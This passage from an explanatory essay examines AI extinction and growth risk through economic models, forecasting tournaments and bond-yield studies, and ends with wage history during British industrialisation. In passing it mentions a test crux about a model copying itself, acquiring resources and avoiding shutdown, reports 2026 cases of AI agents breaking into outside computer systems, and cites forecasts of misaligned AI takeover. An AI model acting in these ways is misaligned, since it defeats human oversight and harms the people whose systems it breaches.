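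Discounting can produce strange results in the other direction. Growiec and Prettner find that, with a discount rate of 3%, growth of 30% and a γ of 1.5, people should accept extinction that is certain to happen, as long as it comes at least 196 years after AI takes over. At that discount rate, a year of life 196 years away counts for less than 0.3% as much as a year today.

### One planner choosing for everyone

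All these calculations assume a benevolent planner who weighs everyone's interests. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person faces the same 10% risk of dying either way. Many people would disagree, and Jones accepts that this could justify more caution. Growiec and Prettner distinguish the two cases because survivors can have children if only part of the population dies, but extinction leaves nobody to rebuild the species.

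The result also depends on the planner's idea of fairness. Growiec and Prettner describe planners who maximize total welfare, maximize average welfare, or care only about the worst-off person. A planner who cares only about the worst-off person would place no value on growth that goes entirely to shareholders. Neither their calculations nor Jones's include any dislike of inequality.

In practice, a few company executives and political leaders will probably make the decision. Jones told SIEPR that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival would accept an even higher risk. An executive also receives an unusually large share of the gains while risking only one life, as everyone else does.

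Jones told Gilson that the race between AI companies is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing even though all of them would be better off if everyone slowed down. Even cautious executives can tell themselves that the danger will come anyway and that they are more careful than their rivals. They then compare the risk of racing with the risk of letting someone else win, so they may accept a gamble that they would refuse if they could choose for the whole world.

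## How forecasters rate explosive growth and extinction, and why they do not converge

Jones made up the extinction risks in his calculations because nobody can measure them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 169 people to estimate such risks in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Roughly half were superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were measured as very accurate, and the rest were experts. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) calls them all AI experts, but according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the group also included graduate students with a background in synthetic biology and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general.

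### What the tournament found

The tournament ran from June to October. Participants worked in teams, which wrote up the main arguments for high and low forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* mentions cash prizes for accuracy. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so for the long-range questions the organizers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. The idea was that a person can do this well only by understanding the best arguments on the other side.

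These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| The world economy grows more than 15% in one year | 2.75% | 25% |

The growth question compared each year's output with the highest in any earlier year, so a recovery from a slump would not count. Its threshold is still easier to reach than explosive growth, because the world economy, which grows about 3% a year, would have to grow only five times as fast for one year.

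Both groups thought a year of very fast growth was seven or eight times as likely as extinction. They disagreed much more about how likely AI was to cause either outcome than about how the two likelihoods compared. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that both superforecasters and experts made AI a priority for extra resources.

The superforecasters gave a 75% chance that Bostrom would agree by 2100 that AGI exists, according to the researcher Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute. If 15% growth can come only after AGI, their medians imply a chance of about 4% that AGI, once it exists, brings a year of such growth before 2100. One participant in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, gave a 65% chance of explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of tasks. The two conditions are not identical, since Bostrom might recognize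 AGI long before it did most of the world's work. But most of the gap is about what advanced AI would do to the economy, and much less is about whether anyone will build it.

The growth figures are weaker evidence of disagreement than they seem. Asterisk reports that the superforecasters' median fell from 5% to 2.5% during the tournament while the AI experts' stayed at 25%. In Hadshar's breakdown, the 25% comes from only five AI experts, and the median for experts of all kinds was 19%. After the tournament, 23 AI experts answered the same question in a survey that didn't reward accuracy. Their median was 5%, compared with 3% for the superforecasters.

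The AI experts in that survey also gave the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as the same 15% growth in a year. Their median was 15%, three times their figure for such growth by 2100. An event cannot be more likely to happen by 2070 than by 2100, so some of them must have contradicted themselves. Perhaps the words "transformative AI" brought to mind a more vivid scenario than a question about growth alone. Because a change of wording can triple an answer, a tenfold disagreement about growth is hard to take literally.

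### What AI researchers say in larger surveys

A survey can reach far more AI researchers than a tournament, but it gives them less time to think and no reward for accuracy. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the median answer was 5% or 10%. Both medians are higher than the 3% from the tournament's AI experts, but some versions of the question also counted a permanent loss of human control, which people could survive.

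The wording of a question can change the answers in such surveys a lot. A commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, who looked into the AI Impacts survey and a newer one by the Forecasting Research Institute, mentions a case in which the answer changed by a factor of 750,000 depending on the wording. The 2023 survey is good evidence that fear of extinction is common among AI researchers, but poor evidence that the true risk is 5% rather than 1% or 20%.

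### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI later achieved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
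| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The four results would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they are far from it, because the rapid improvement of language models explains all four.

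The experts' faith in technology helped them less on other questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also far overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts were again further off. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Typical individuals in both groups did much better than members of the public, but no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

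The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risks, so that accuracy doesn't show whom to trust about extinction. A forecaster could be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it is dangerous, or the reverse.

### Eight more weeks of argument

One explanation for the lack of agreement was that participants had not engaged with each other enough. Astral Codex Ten suggested that many of them had barely encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and had to consider a dozen other questions at the same time. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller project on AI alone.

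It recruited eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. It also recruited eleven people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers, who were expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Participants each spent 25 to 100 hours on the project, though Asterisk gives a range of 20 to 80. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's views.

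Rosenberg and colleagues report these medians:

| Forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (start of project) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (end of project) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
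| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A takeover that left most people alive would not count, so the figures leave out part of what many pessimists fear.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because the skeptics had persuaded them. Each side could summarize the other's best arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem.

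The two sides agreed that very capable AI will probably arrive this century, and they gave surprisingly similar estimates of the chance of severe harm over a thousand years. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant way, including physically; how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals; how hard it is to kill everyone; and how well society would respond. The skeptics were not optimists in Andreessen's sense, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

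Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. AI's near-term effects on the economy were a weak crux. News about jobs and growth in the next few years may settle a lot about who gains and loses, but these participants did not expect to learn much from it about extinction.

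Forecasters do not converge partly because someone who thinks the risk is very low should also think they are unlikely to raise their estimate much. A person's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should therefore see at most a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

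### Why the arguments changed so few minds

An author in Asterisk who doubts that AI will cause explosive growth argues that the disagreement persists because the arguments on both sides are weak evidence, so people mostly keep the beliefs they started with. Those beliefs come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI. The author's example is Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth stays ordinary under some assumptions and becomes infinite under others. The model gives readers little reason to abandon whichever assumptions they already find more natural.

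Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, makes the claim more precise:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence here is how many times more likely the evidence would be if a catastrophe were coming than if it were not. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and a 0.12% chance is odds of about 1 to 832. Evidence would need a strength of about 208 to move a skeptic from 0.12% to 20%. Evidence with a strength of 2 would move the skeptic only to 0.24%.

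The same argument would move a person at 20% up to 33%, so the gap in percentage points would grow. The two groups could therefore fail to converge even if the arguments were strong, because good evidence pushes both sides in the same direction. The small size of the changes is better evidence that the arguments were weak. The median skeptic's odds rose by about a fifth in two months, and the median concerned participant's odds fell by a quarter. Some arguments may also have had no effect because people had already taken them into account.

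A rival explanation is that people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to become AI safety researchers, and may then hear mostly from others who agree. In the tournament, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every kind of extinction risk, including nuclear weapons and biological threats. One would expect this if worried people choose to study risks, but also if the experts knew more. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes how many people in AI safety have come to share a belief in imminent superintelligence, but adds that people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously too. For example, 13 members of the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe.

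Selection can explain why the groups started far apart, especially in the 2023 project, where the organizers chose people because they disagreed. It doesn't explain why 80 hours of contact with the other side changed so little, but social ties might. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new information, but conformity would produce much the same pattern.

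Another explanation is that the groups used different reference classes, the sets of past cases that people use to judge a new one. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. Neither class fits AI well, because past slow change did not involve machines smarter than people, and the mammals did not build or train humans as people build and train AI.

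Skeptics also said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while some concerned participants said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. For example, if extinction requires five independent failures, each with a probability of 50%, the risk is about 3%. But if survival requires five independent safeguards, each 80% likely to hold, the risk is about 67%. Both framings sound reasonable, and the choice between them affects the estimate far more than small changes to the individual probabilities.

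This explanation supports Asterisk's, because a starting belief consists largely of a reference class. It also helps explain why the skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments, which they thought had a poor record of predicting the future.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, favour an explanation based on incentives. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon. In the tournament, strong believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried other people were. Weak evidence could also explain the extreme long-range forecasts, because starting beliefs matter most where evidence is thinnest. It is a weaker explanation for why the believers misjudged other people, so wishful or defensive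 thinking probably played some part. The tournament's rewards did little to counter such thinking, since participants could earn them by predicting the other side's answers without accepting any of its arguments.

Evidence seems to bring forecasters closer together than argument does. In 2022 the superforecasters expected advanced AI in 2060 and the experts in 2046. In a later panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the superforecasters' median date for AGI, if it comes at all, was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. The panels used different definitions and may have included different people, but visible progress in AI probably narrowed the gap when months of debate could not. Leading models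 already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, so even the 2028 forecast may turn out to be too late.

The dispute about growth may therefore be easier to resolve than the one about extinction. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) notes that forecasts of AI's addition to annual growth range from 0.1% to 30%, and traces the difference to three assumptions whose predictions people can already test. If weak links hold back growth, that should show up in output within years. Decisive evidence about extinction is harder to get, because nobody would be left to revise a forecast after it happened. But the skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would change their minds. The 2026 cases of AI agents breaking into outside computer systems are closer to such a demonstration than a theoretical argument is,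 although breaking into a system is not the same as an AI copying itself and resisting shutdown.

### How a rare extreme changes a forecast

Disagreement about small probabilities matters because a rare outcome can dominate the mean of a forecast while barely affecting the median. Suppose the economy has a 99% chance of growing 2.5% a year for 25 years and a 1% chance of growing 30% a year. It would end up 1.025²⁵ ≈ 1.85 times as large as today in the first case and 1.3²⁵ ≈ 706 times as large in the second.

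| Summary | How to calculate it | Size of the economy after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle outcome | 1.85 times today's |
| Mean | 0.99 × 1.85 + 0.01 × 706 | 8.9 times |
| Average of logarithms | 1.85^0.99 × 706^0.01 | 1.97 times |

The median suits someone who wants to know what to expect in an ordinary future, such as an official planning a city's water supply. But it doesn't reflect the possibility of a boom, and would still be 1.85 if the chance of one were 49%.

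The mean suits decisions in which every extra dollar counts equally. A very large fund that makes many small, unrelated bets should care about the mean, because its gains and losses will roughly average out. But a mean of 8.9 doesn't describe what anyone is likely to experience, because the economy ends up either far smaller or far larger than that. The mean also depends almost entirely on the chance of a boom, which is the least certain number. If that chance is 2% instead of 1%, the mean rises to about 16.

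Averaging logarithms suits someone who values each doubling of income equally, as log utility in Jones's model assumes. The result is 1.97, only slightly above the median of 1.85, because the boom to 706 has only a 1% chance and adds fewer than nine doublings. With Jones's γ of 2, the boom counts for even less, and the gamble is worth about as much as a certain economy 1.87 times today's.

Some decisions don't require any of these averages. A legislature deciding whether to pass a tax that applies only if AI profits soar needs to know how likely the boom is and what it would look like. The averages also don't show who would receive the money. The boom economy is about 380 times as large as the ordinary one, so the labor share could fall from 60% to 0.16% before workers as a group earned less than in the ordinary case, though some workers could still lose everything.

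Replacing the 1% chance of a boom with a 1% chance of extinction leaves the median at 1.85 and lowers the mean only to 1.84, so the risk barely shows in either. Averaging logarithms gives extinction too much weight, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs every other outcome. A decision about extinction should use the probability itself and a value for the lives at stake, as Jones's calculations do.

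The same choice comes up when combining several people's forecasts. At the end of the 2023 project, the eleven skeptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe was 0.12%, but their mean was 0.46%, because a few of them gave figures as high as 2%. Someone who thinks each skeptic is equally likely to have the right probability should use the mean, which is almost four times the median.

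## What bond prices reveal about expectations of extreme outcomes

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament had little to lose if they were wrong about 2100. Investors who lend money to the US government for up to 30 years have more at stake, so the prices they pay may show how seriously they take either extreme outcome.

A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns at the current price, and it falls when the price rises. The real yield is what remains after inflation. The US government sells ordinary bonds, called Treasuries, and Treasury inflation-protected securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices. TIPS yields therefore measure real interest rates directly.

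### Why both extremes should raise interest rates

The main argument for looking at bonds comes from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. It goes like this:

1. People save so that they will have money when they need it more than they do now.
2. If they expect AI to make them much richer, an extra dollar later is worth less to them, so they save less or borrow more.
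3. If they expect AI to kill them, money for later is worth nothing to them, so they also save less.
4. With fewer lenders and more borrowers, real interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend.

Economists summarize this in the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, and ρ is impatience, or how strongly people prefer to consume now rather than next year. δ is the yearly probability of extinction, g is the expected yearly growth of consumption, and γ is risk aversion, as in Jones's welfare model. The table uses a ρ of 1% and a γ of 2.

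| What people expect | Calculation | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no extinction risk | 1 + 0 + 2 × 2 | 5% |
| 5% growth, no extinction risk | 1 + 0 + 2 × 5 | 11% |
| 2% growth, 1% yearly extinction risk | 1 + 1 + 2 × 2 | 6% |
| 2% growth, 6% yearly extinction risk | 1 + 6 + 2 × 2 | 11% |

Three extra percentage points of growth add six points to the interest rate, and each point of extinction risk adds one. The two rows with an 11% rate reach it for very different reasons, so a rise in interest rates alone doesn't show whether investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction.

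The rule treats growth as certain. If a boom is only possible, it raises yields by much less than the rule implies. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the economy grows 30% a year for the next ten years and a 90% chance that it grows 2% a year. Average growth is then 2.8 points higher than if 2% were certain, which under the rule would add 5.6 points to the real yield. But with a γ of 2, the ten-year real yield rises by only about one point, because bonds are worth most to their owners if they don't become rich, and there is still a 90% chance that they won't. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years would raise the yield by almost exactly the same amount.

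In the January 2023 post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. They prefer bonds to stocks as evidence because AI's effect on stock prices is ambiguous. Fast growth would raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and extinction would end them.

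Chow and colleagues find that higher real interest rates have tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years, using data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Survey data from 89 countries show a similar pattern. Other economists have found a weak or even negative relationship, often using shorter-term rates. None of these data include growth anywhere near the 30% a year that Chow and colleagues count as transformative, so applying the rule to such growth means extrapolating far beyond the evidence.

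Another problem is that new products could keep extra wealth valuable, as in Trammell's argument about Jones's model, and so give people more reason to save. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) includes this objection, putting it as economic growth "is not really one thing". A reply in *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* accepts the point but notes that new goods have historically only slowed the fall in the value of extra consumption. If so, low rates would still be some evidence that investors do not expect general AI soon.

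### What happened around 30 model releases

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how rates change around AI news. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term Treasury and TIPS yields fell around these releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the rule, yields should rise if a new model makes either extreme seem more likely.

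The two economists then sorted the releases using forecasts from the platform Metaculus. They counted a release as good news for AI progress if the median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around the time of the release, and as bad news if it moved later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 good-news releases. Around the other 13, the changes in yields were too small to distinguish from chance.

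Yields move every day, so Andrews and Farboodi used three tests to check whether the pattern could be luck:

- The random-date test draws 5,000 sets of fake release dates, with the same number in each year as the real ones, and counts how often they produce an equally extreme change.
- The time-shift test keeps the real release dates but slides the record of yields backward or forward by up to 199 trading days. It allows for the possibility that one lab's release prompts another's.
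- The ranking test checks whether the releases that moved the Metaculus date closest were also those with the biggest falls in yields.

The P values in the table are for the two tests that measure the size of the fall, and they are corrected for testing many kinds of bonds at once.

| Releases and window | P, random dates | P, time shift |
|---|---|---|
| All, 15 trading days each side | 0.039 | 0.080 |
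| All, 30 trading days each side | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| Good news, 15 days each side | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| Good news, 30 days each side | 0.040 | 0.120 |

The ranking test gave a p-value of 0.003 for the shorter window and 0.441 for the longer one, so the evidence for a fall is fairly strong in the weeks right around a release and weaker over the full twelve weeks.

Andrews and Farboodi also tested the result by leaving out one, two or three dates at a time. The fall around good-news releases always kept its direction, though some omissions made it statistically insignificant. This check matters because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which could have distorted the result. The fall also held up in comparisons with the dates of central bank meetings, inflation reports and Treasury auctions.

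Two details are harder to explain. First, yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Some outsiders see models early, but METR, for example, got GPT-4.5 only seven days ahead. Second, neither the S&P 500 stock index nor the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia moved unusually, apart from short periods early in the windows. One might expect news that moves government bond prices to move Nvidia's share price too, although the effects on stocks can cancel out.

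### How the interpretation changed

The original paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), covered only models released in 2023 and 2024. At the time, Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors had lowered their expectations of growth, their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome, or both, and that new models might have made investors more pessimistic. Andrews and Farboodi kept this interpretation in a second version that year.

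That interpretation looks much less natural in the 2026 version, because yields fell mostly when AI seemed to be advancing faster. Investors would not normally respond to good news about a technology by expecting less growth from it. They might if they thought AI would displace workers without adding much to output, but Andrews and Farboodi now treat this as one of several possible explanations and write that they cannot tell from their data which is right.

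The sizes of these effects are also hard to believe. In the simple model, with a γ of 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of yearly risk. For the chance of an extreme outcome to fall by 2.9 points, it must have been at least 2.9% a year in late 2022, which compounds to nearly 60% over 30 years. Very few investors can have thought an extreme outcome was that likely.

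The relative prices of ordinary Treasuries and TIPS also suggest that a lower chance of extremes can't be the whole explanation. If people are dead or have everything they want, payments from either bond are equally useless to them, so a change in the chance of such an outcome shouldn't affect the ratio between the two prices. But around the releases, ordinary Treasuries became more expensive relative to TIPS at maturities of nine years and longer, perhaps because investors expected less inflation.

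It is also odd that yields fell on good news but did not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi think the "bad" releases may not have been bad. On a different Metaculus question, the forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases and 0.5 points around the bad-news ones. Investors may have seen progress in both kinds of release.

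### Safer government debt

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) argues that yields fell because AI makes the US government more likely to pay its debts without inflation or other trouble. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises government spending. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower every year for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by $43 billion.

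Kung and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt and, if investors fully took it into account, lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 0.7 points. They also calculate that yields fell by 0.09 points in the fifteen days around a release. By these estimates, a rise of only about 0.013 points in investors' annual growth forecasts would explain that fall, which is much easier to believe than a 60% chance of doom or utopia.

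This explanation doesn't fit other prices well. If US government debt had become safer, the cost of insuring it against default should have fallen, but that cost showed no clear pattern around the releases. The explanation also depends on Congress keeping the extra revenue. Kung and colleagues point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. In their estimate, they also assume that taxes keep pace with growth. If AI moves income from workers to owners, as in many of the economic models, revenue could fall short because governments tax labor more than capital.

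### Gains that go to savers and owners

Yields can also fall because of who receives the gains from AI. For example, rich households save a larger share of their income than others do, so if AI makes them richer, they have more to invest and lend, which pushes interest rates down. This can happen even if everyone's consumption rises. Andrews and Farboodi describe a model of this kind from Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), in which the lower rates also help keep AI companies' share prices high.

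The other, gloomier version concerns ownership. The g in the Ramsey rule should be the growth that bond buyers expect in their own consumption. Suppose AI raises total growth from 2% to 11%, but the people who buy safe bonds own no AI companies and expect their own consumption to grow by 1% a year instead of 2%. They save more because they expect to need the money, and with a γ of 2, the interest rate falls by two percentage points even though the economy is booming.

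The economist Caleb Maresca has built a full model of this, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarizes. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. These results depend on barriers that stop people from trading away their risks. Without those barriers, owners who expected to be rich would borrow from worried workers until interest rates rose again.

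Expectations about how AI's gains will be distributed can also push interest rates up. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), an earlier paper by the same economist, models households that compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%. So neither a rise nor a fall in yields shows whether investors expect inequality.

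Nvidia's share price is also a problem for both versions of the distributional explanation, because if good AI news makes owners richer, the shares they own should go up. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no publicly traded shares when they released these models, so some of the gain may not have shown up in share prices. Data on who bought the bonds would test the explanation most directly, but Andrews and Farboodi have none.

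### Open and closed models

The best hint that ownership matters comes from *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026), which compares 24 closed releases with 23 open ones, including models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model controls it and charges for access. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 points around the median closed release and rose by about 0.1 points around the median open one. Across all the releases combined, the effect was roughly zero.

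Closed and open models use similar technology, so progress in AI alone does not explain the difference in yields. Closed models may concentrate the gains in a few companies, while open ones may spread them more widely. In that case, bond buyers without AI shares would expect to do worse after a closed release and better after an open one, which would move yields as Björkegren found. He also mentions other explanations, such as that an open model might lead many companies to borrow to build their own systems, which would raise interest rates regardless of who eventually gained.

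His results also make Andrews and Farboodi's main finding less certain. The 2026 version of their paper separates releases that moved the Metaculus date closer from those that moved it away, but he found no meaningful difference between the two groups. In some of his own tests, though, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around the good-news releases, but the statistical evidence was weaker. With so few releases, another year of data could change either result.

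### Why nobody can collect on a bet on extinction

Markets usually correct mistakes because people who notice them can make money. Someone who thinks that bond buyers underestimate the risk of extinction has no good way to profit. They could borrow now and spend the money before extinction, but few people can borrow large sums for 30 years. They could bet that bond prices will fall, but they would profit only if other investors became frightened early enough for them to spend the winnings. People who expect unlimited abundance also have little reason to bet on it, because they would hardly need the winnings if they were right.

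People have much more reason to bet on outcomes in which they are alive and money still matters. A worker who fears losing income to AI, for example, would find savings most useful if that happened. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) argues that investors may buy AI stocks as insurance against AI reducing their consumption, in which case high prices for these stocks could partly reflect fear. (An AI system wrote most of the paper, apart from the preface.) Bond and stock prices should therefore contain more information about who gains or loses from AI than about extinction. However, wealthy people's expectations affect prices most, and people with no savings may have no effect on them even if they are right about AI.

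Even a perfectly efficient bond market would not settle the dispute between the forecasters. At the end of the 2023 project, the concerned participants gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 0.3% a year, which would add only about 0.3 percentage points to real yields. Yields often move that much for reasons unrelated to AI. The skeptics' 0.12% would add almost nothing. Bond prices can provide evidence that most investors do not expect explosive growth or extinction within a few years, but not evidence against a smaller or more distant risk.

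### Long-term yields in late 2026

Yields rose a lot in 2026, which might look like late support for Chow and colleagues. In August, real yields on 30-year US bonds were about 3%, near an 18-year high (Robertson, 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). By early October, the nominal ten-year yield had reached 5.34%, the highest since 2002. It then fell to 4.95% on November 3 (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Treasury Yields Ease as 10-Year Rate Stands at 4.9167%*) and was 4.98% on December 1.

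Some investors attribute part of the rise in yields to AI. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reported that a JPMorgan Private Bank strategist thought the rise might reflect an expected productivity boom. But AI can also raise yields without anyone expecting a boom. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in the whole of 2025, and they compete with governments for lenders' money. The US government was also borrowing to cover a deficit of about 6% of GDP.

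Other causes had little to do with AI. Klein's *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually* (2026) noted that American incomes and spending were growing about 7% a year before adjusting for inflation. Higher oil prices and expected interest rate increases also contributed. By December 1, investors considered a Federal Reserve rate increase on December 9 practically certain, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026).

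Evidence from days with bad news for AI is mixed. On October 15, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) reported that the ten-year yield fell 0.09 percentage points despite two high inflation figures, about as much in one day as around a typical model release. But long-term yields hardly moved in early November, when AI stocks fell sharply as investors worried about stricter rules on data centers. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) treats this as a natural experiment showing that deficits, not AI, had driven yields up. A single week is weak evidence for that, because other news could have hidden an effect of the sell-off on yields.

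*AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reports that strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and about 70% of that fifth to expected productivity gains. Expected productivity gains would then explain roughly 14% of the rise, or 0.14 percentage points if yields had risen by one point. At a γ of 2, that corresponds to only 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is close to Acemoglu's estimate and far from anything Andreessen or Amodei describes.

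## What past automation and current workplaces show about winners and losers

Bond yields depend on what investors expect AI to do, while records of jobs, pay and output show who has already gained and lost from earlier waves of automation and in the four years since ChatGPT's release.

### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels wrote that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen argues that Engels was mostly right about the preceding decades. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46%, but the average wage, adjusted for inflation, rose by only 12%. If wages had kept up with output, they would have been about 30% higher by 1840.

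| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen estimates that the labor share fell from about 60% in the late 18th century to about 50% in the mid-19th, while the capital share rose from 20% to over 40%. From 1840 to 1900, wages rose by 123%, faster than output per worker, which rose by 90%, and by 1900 the labor share was back where it had started. But the pause in wage growth had lasted about 60 years, long enough for many people to spend their whole working lives in it.

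Allen explains both phases with one mechanism:

1. New machines made capital more valuable, and the yearly profit rate rose from about 10% to over 20%.
2. Owners saved part of these profits and invested them in more machines.
3. Until there were enough machines to make full use of the new technology, most of the gains went to owners.
4. Once investment had caught up, around the middle of the century, wages rose in line with output.

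The same delay hurts workers in Korinek and colleagues' model of AI. But companies can build data centers in a year or two, whereas British investment took decades to catch up.

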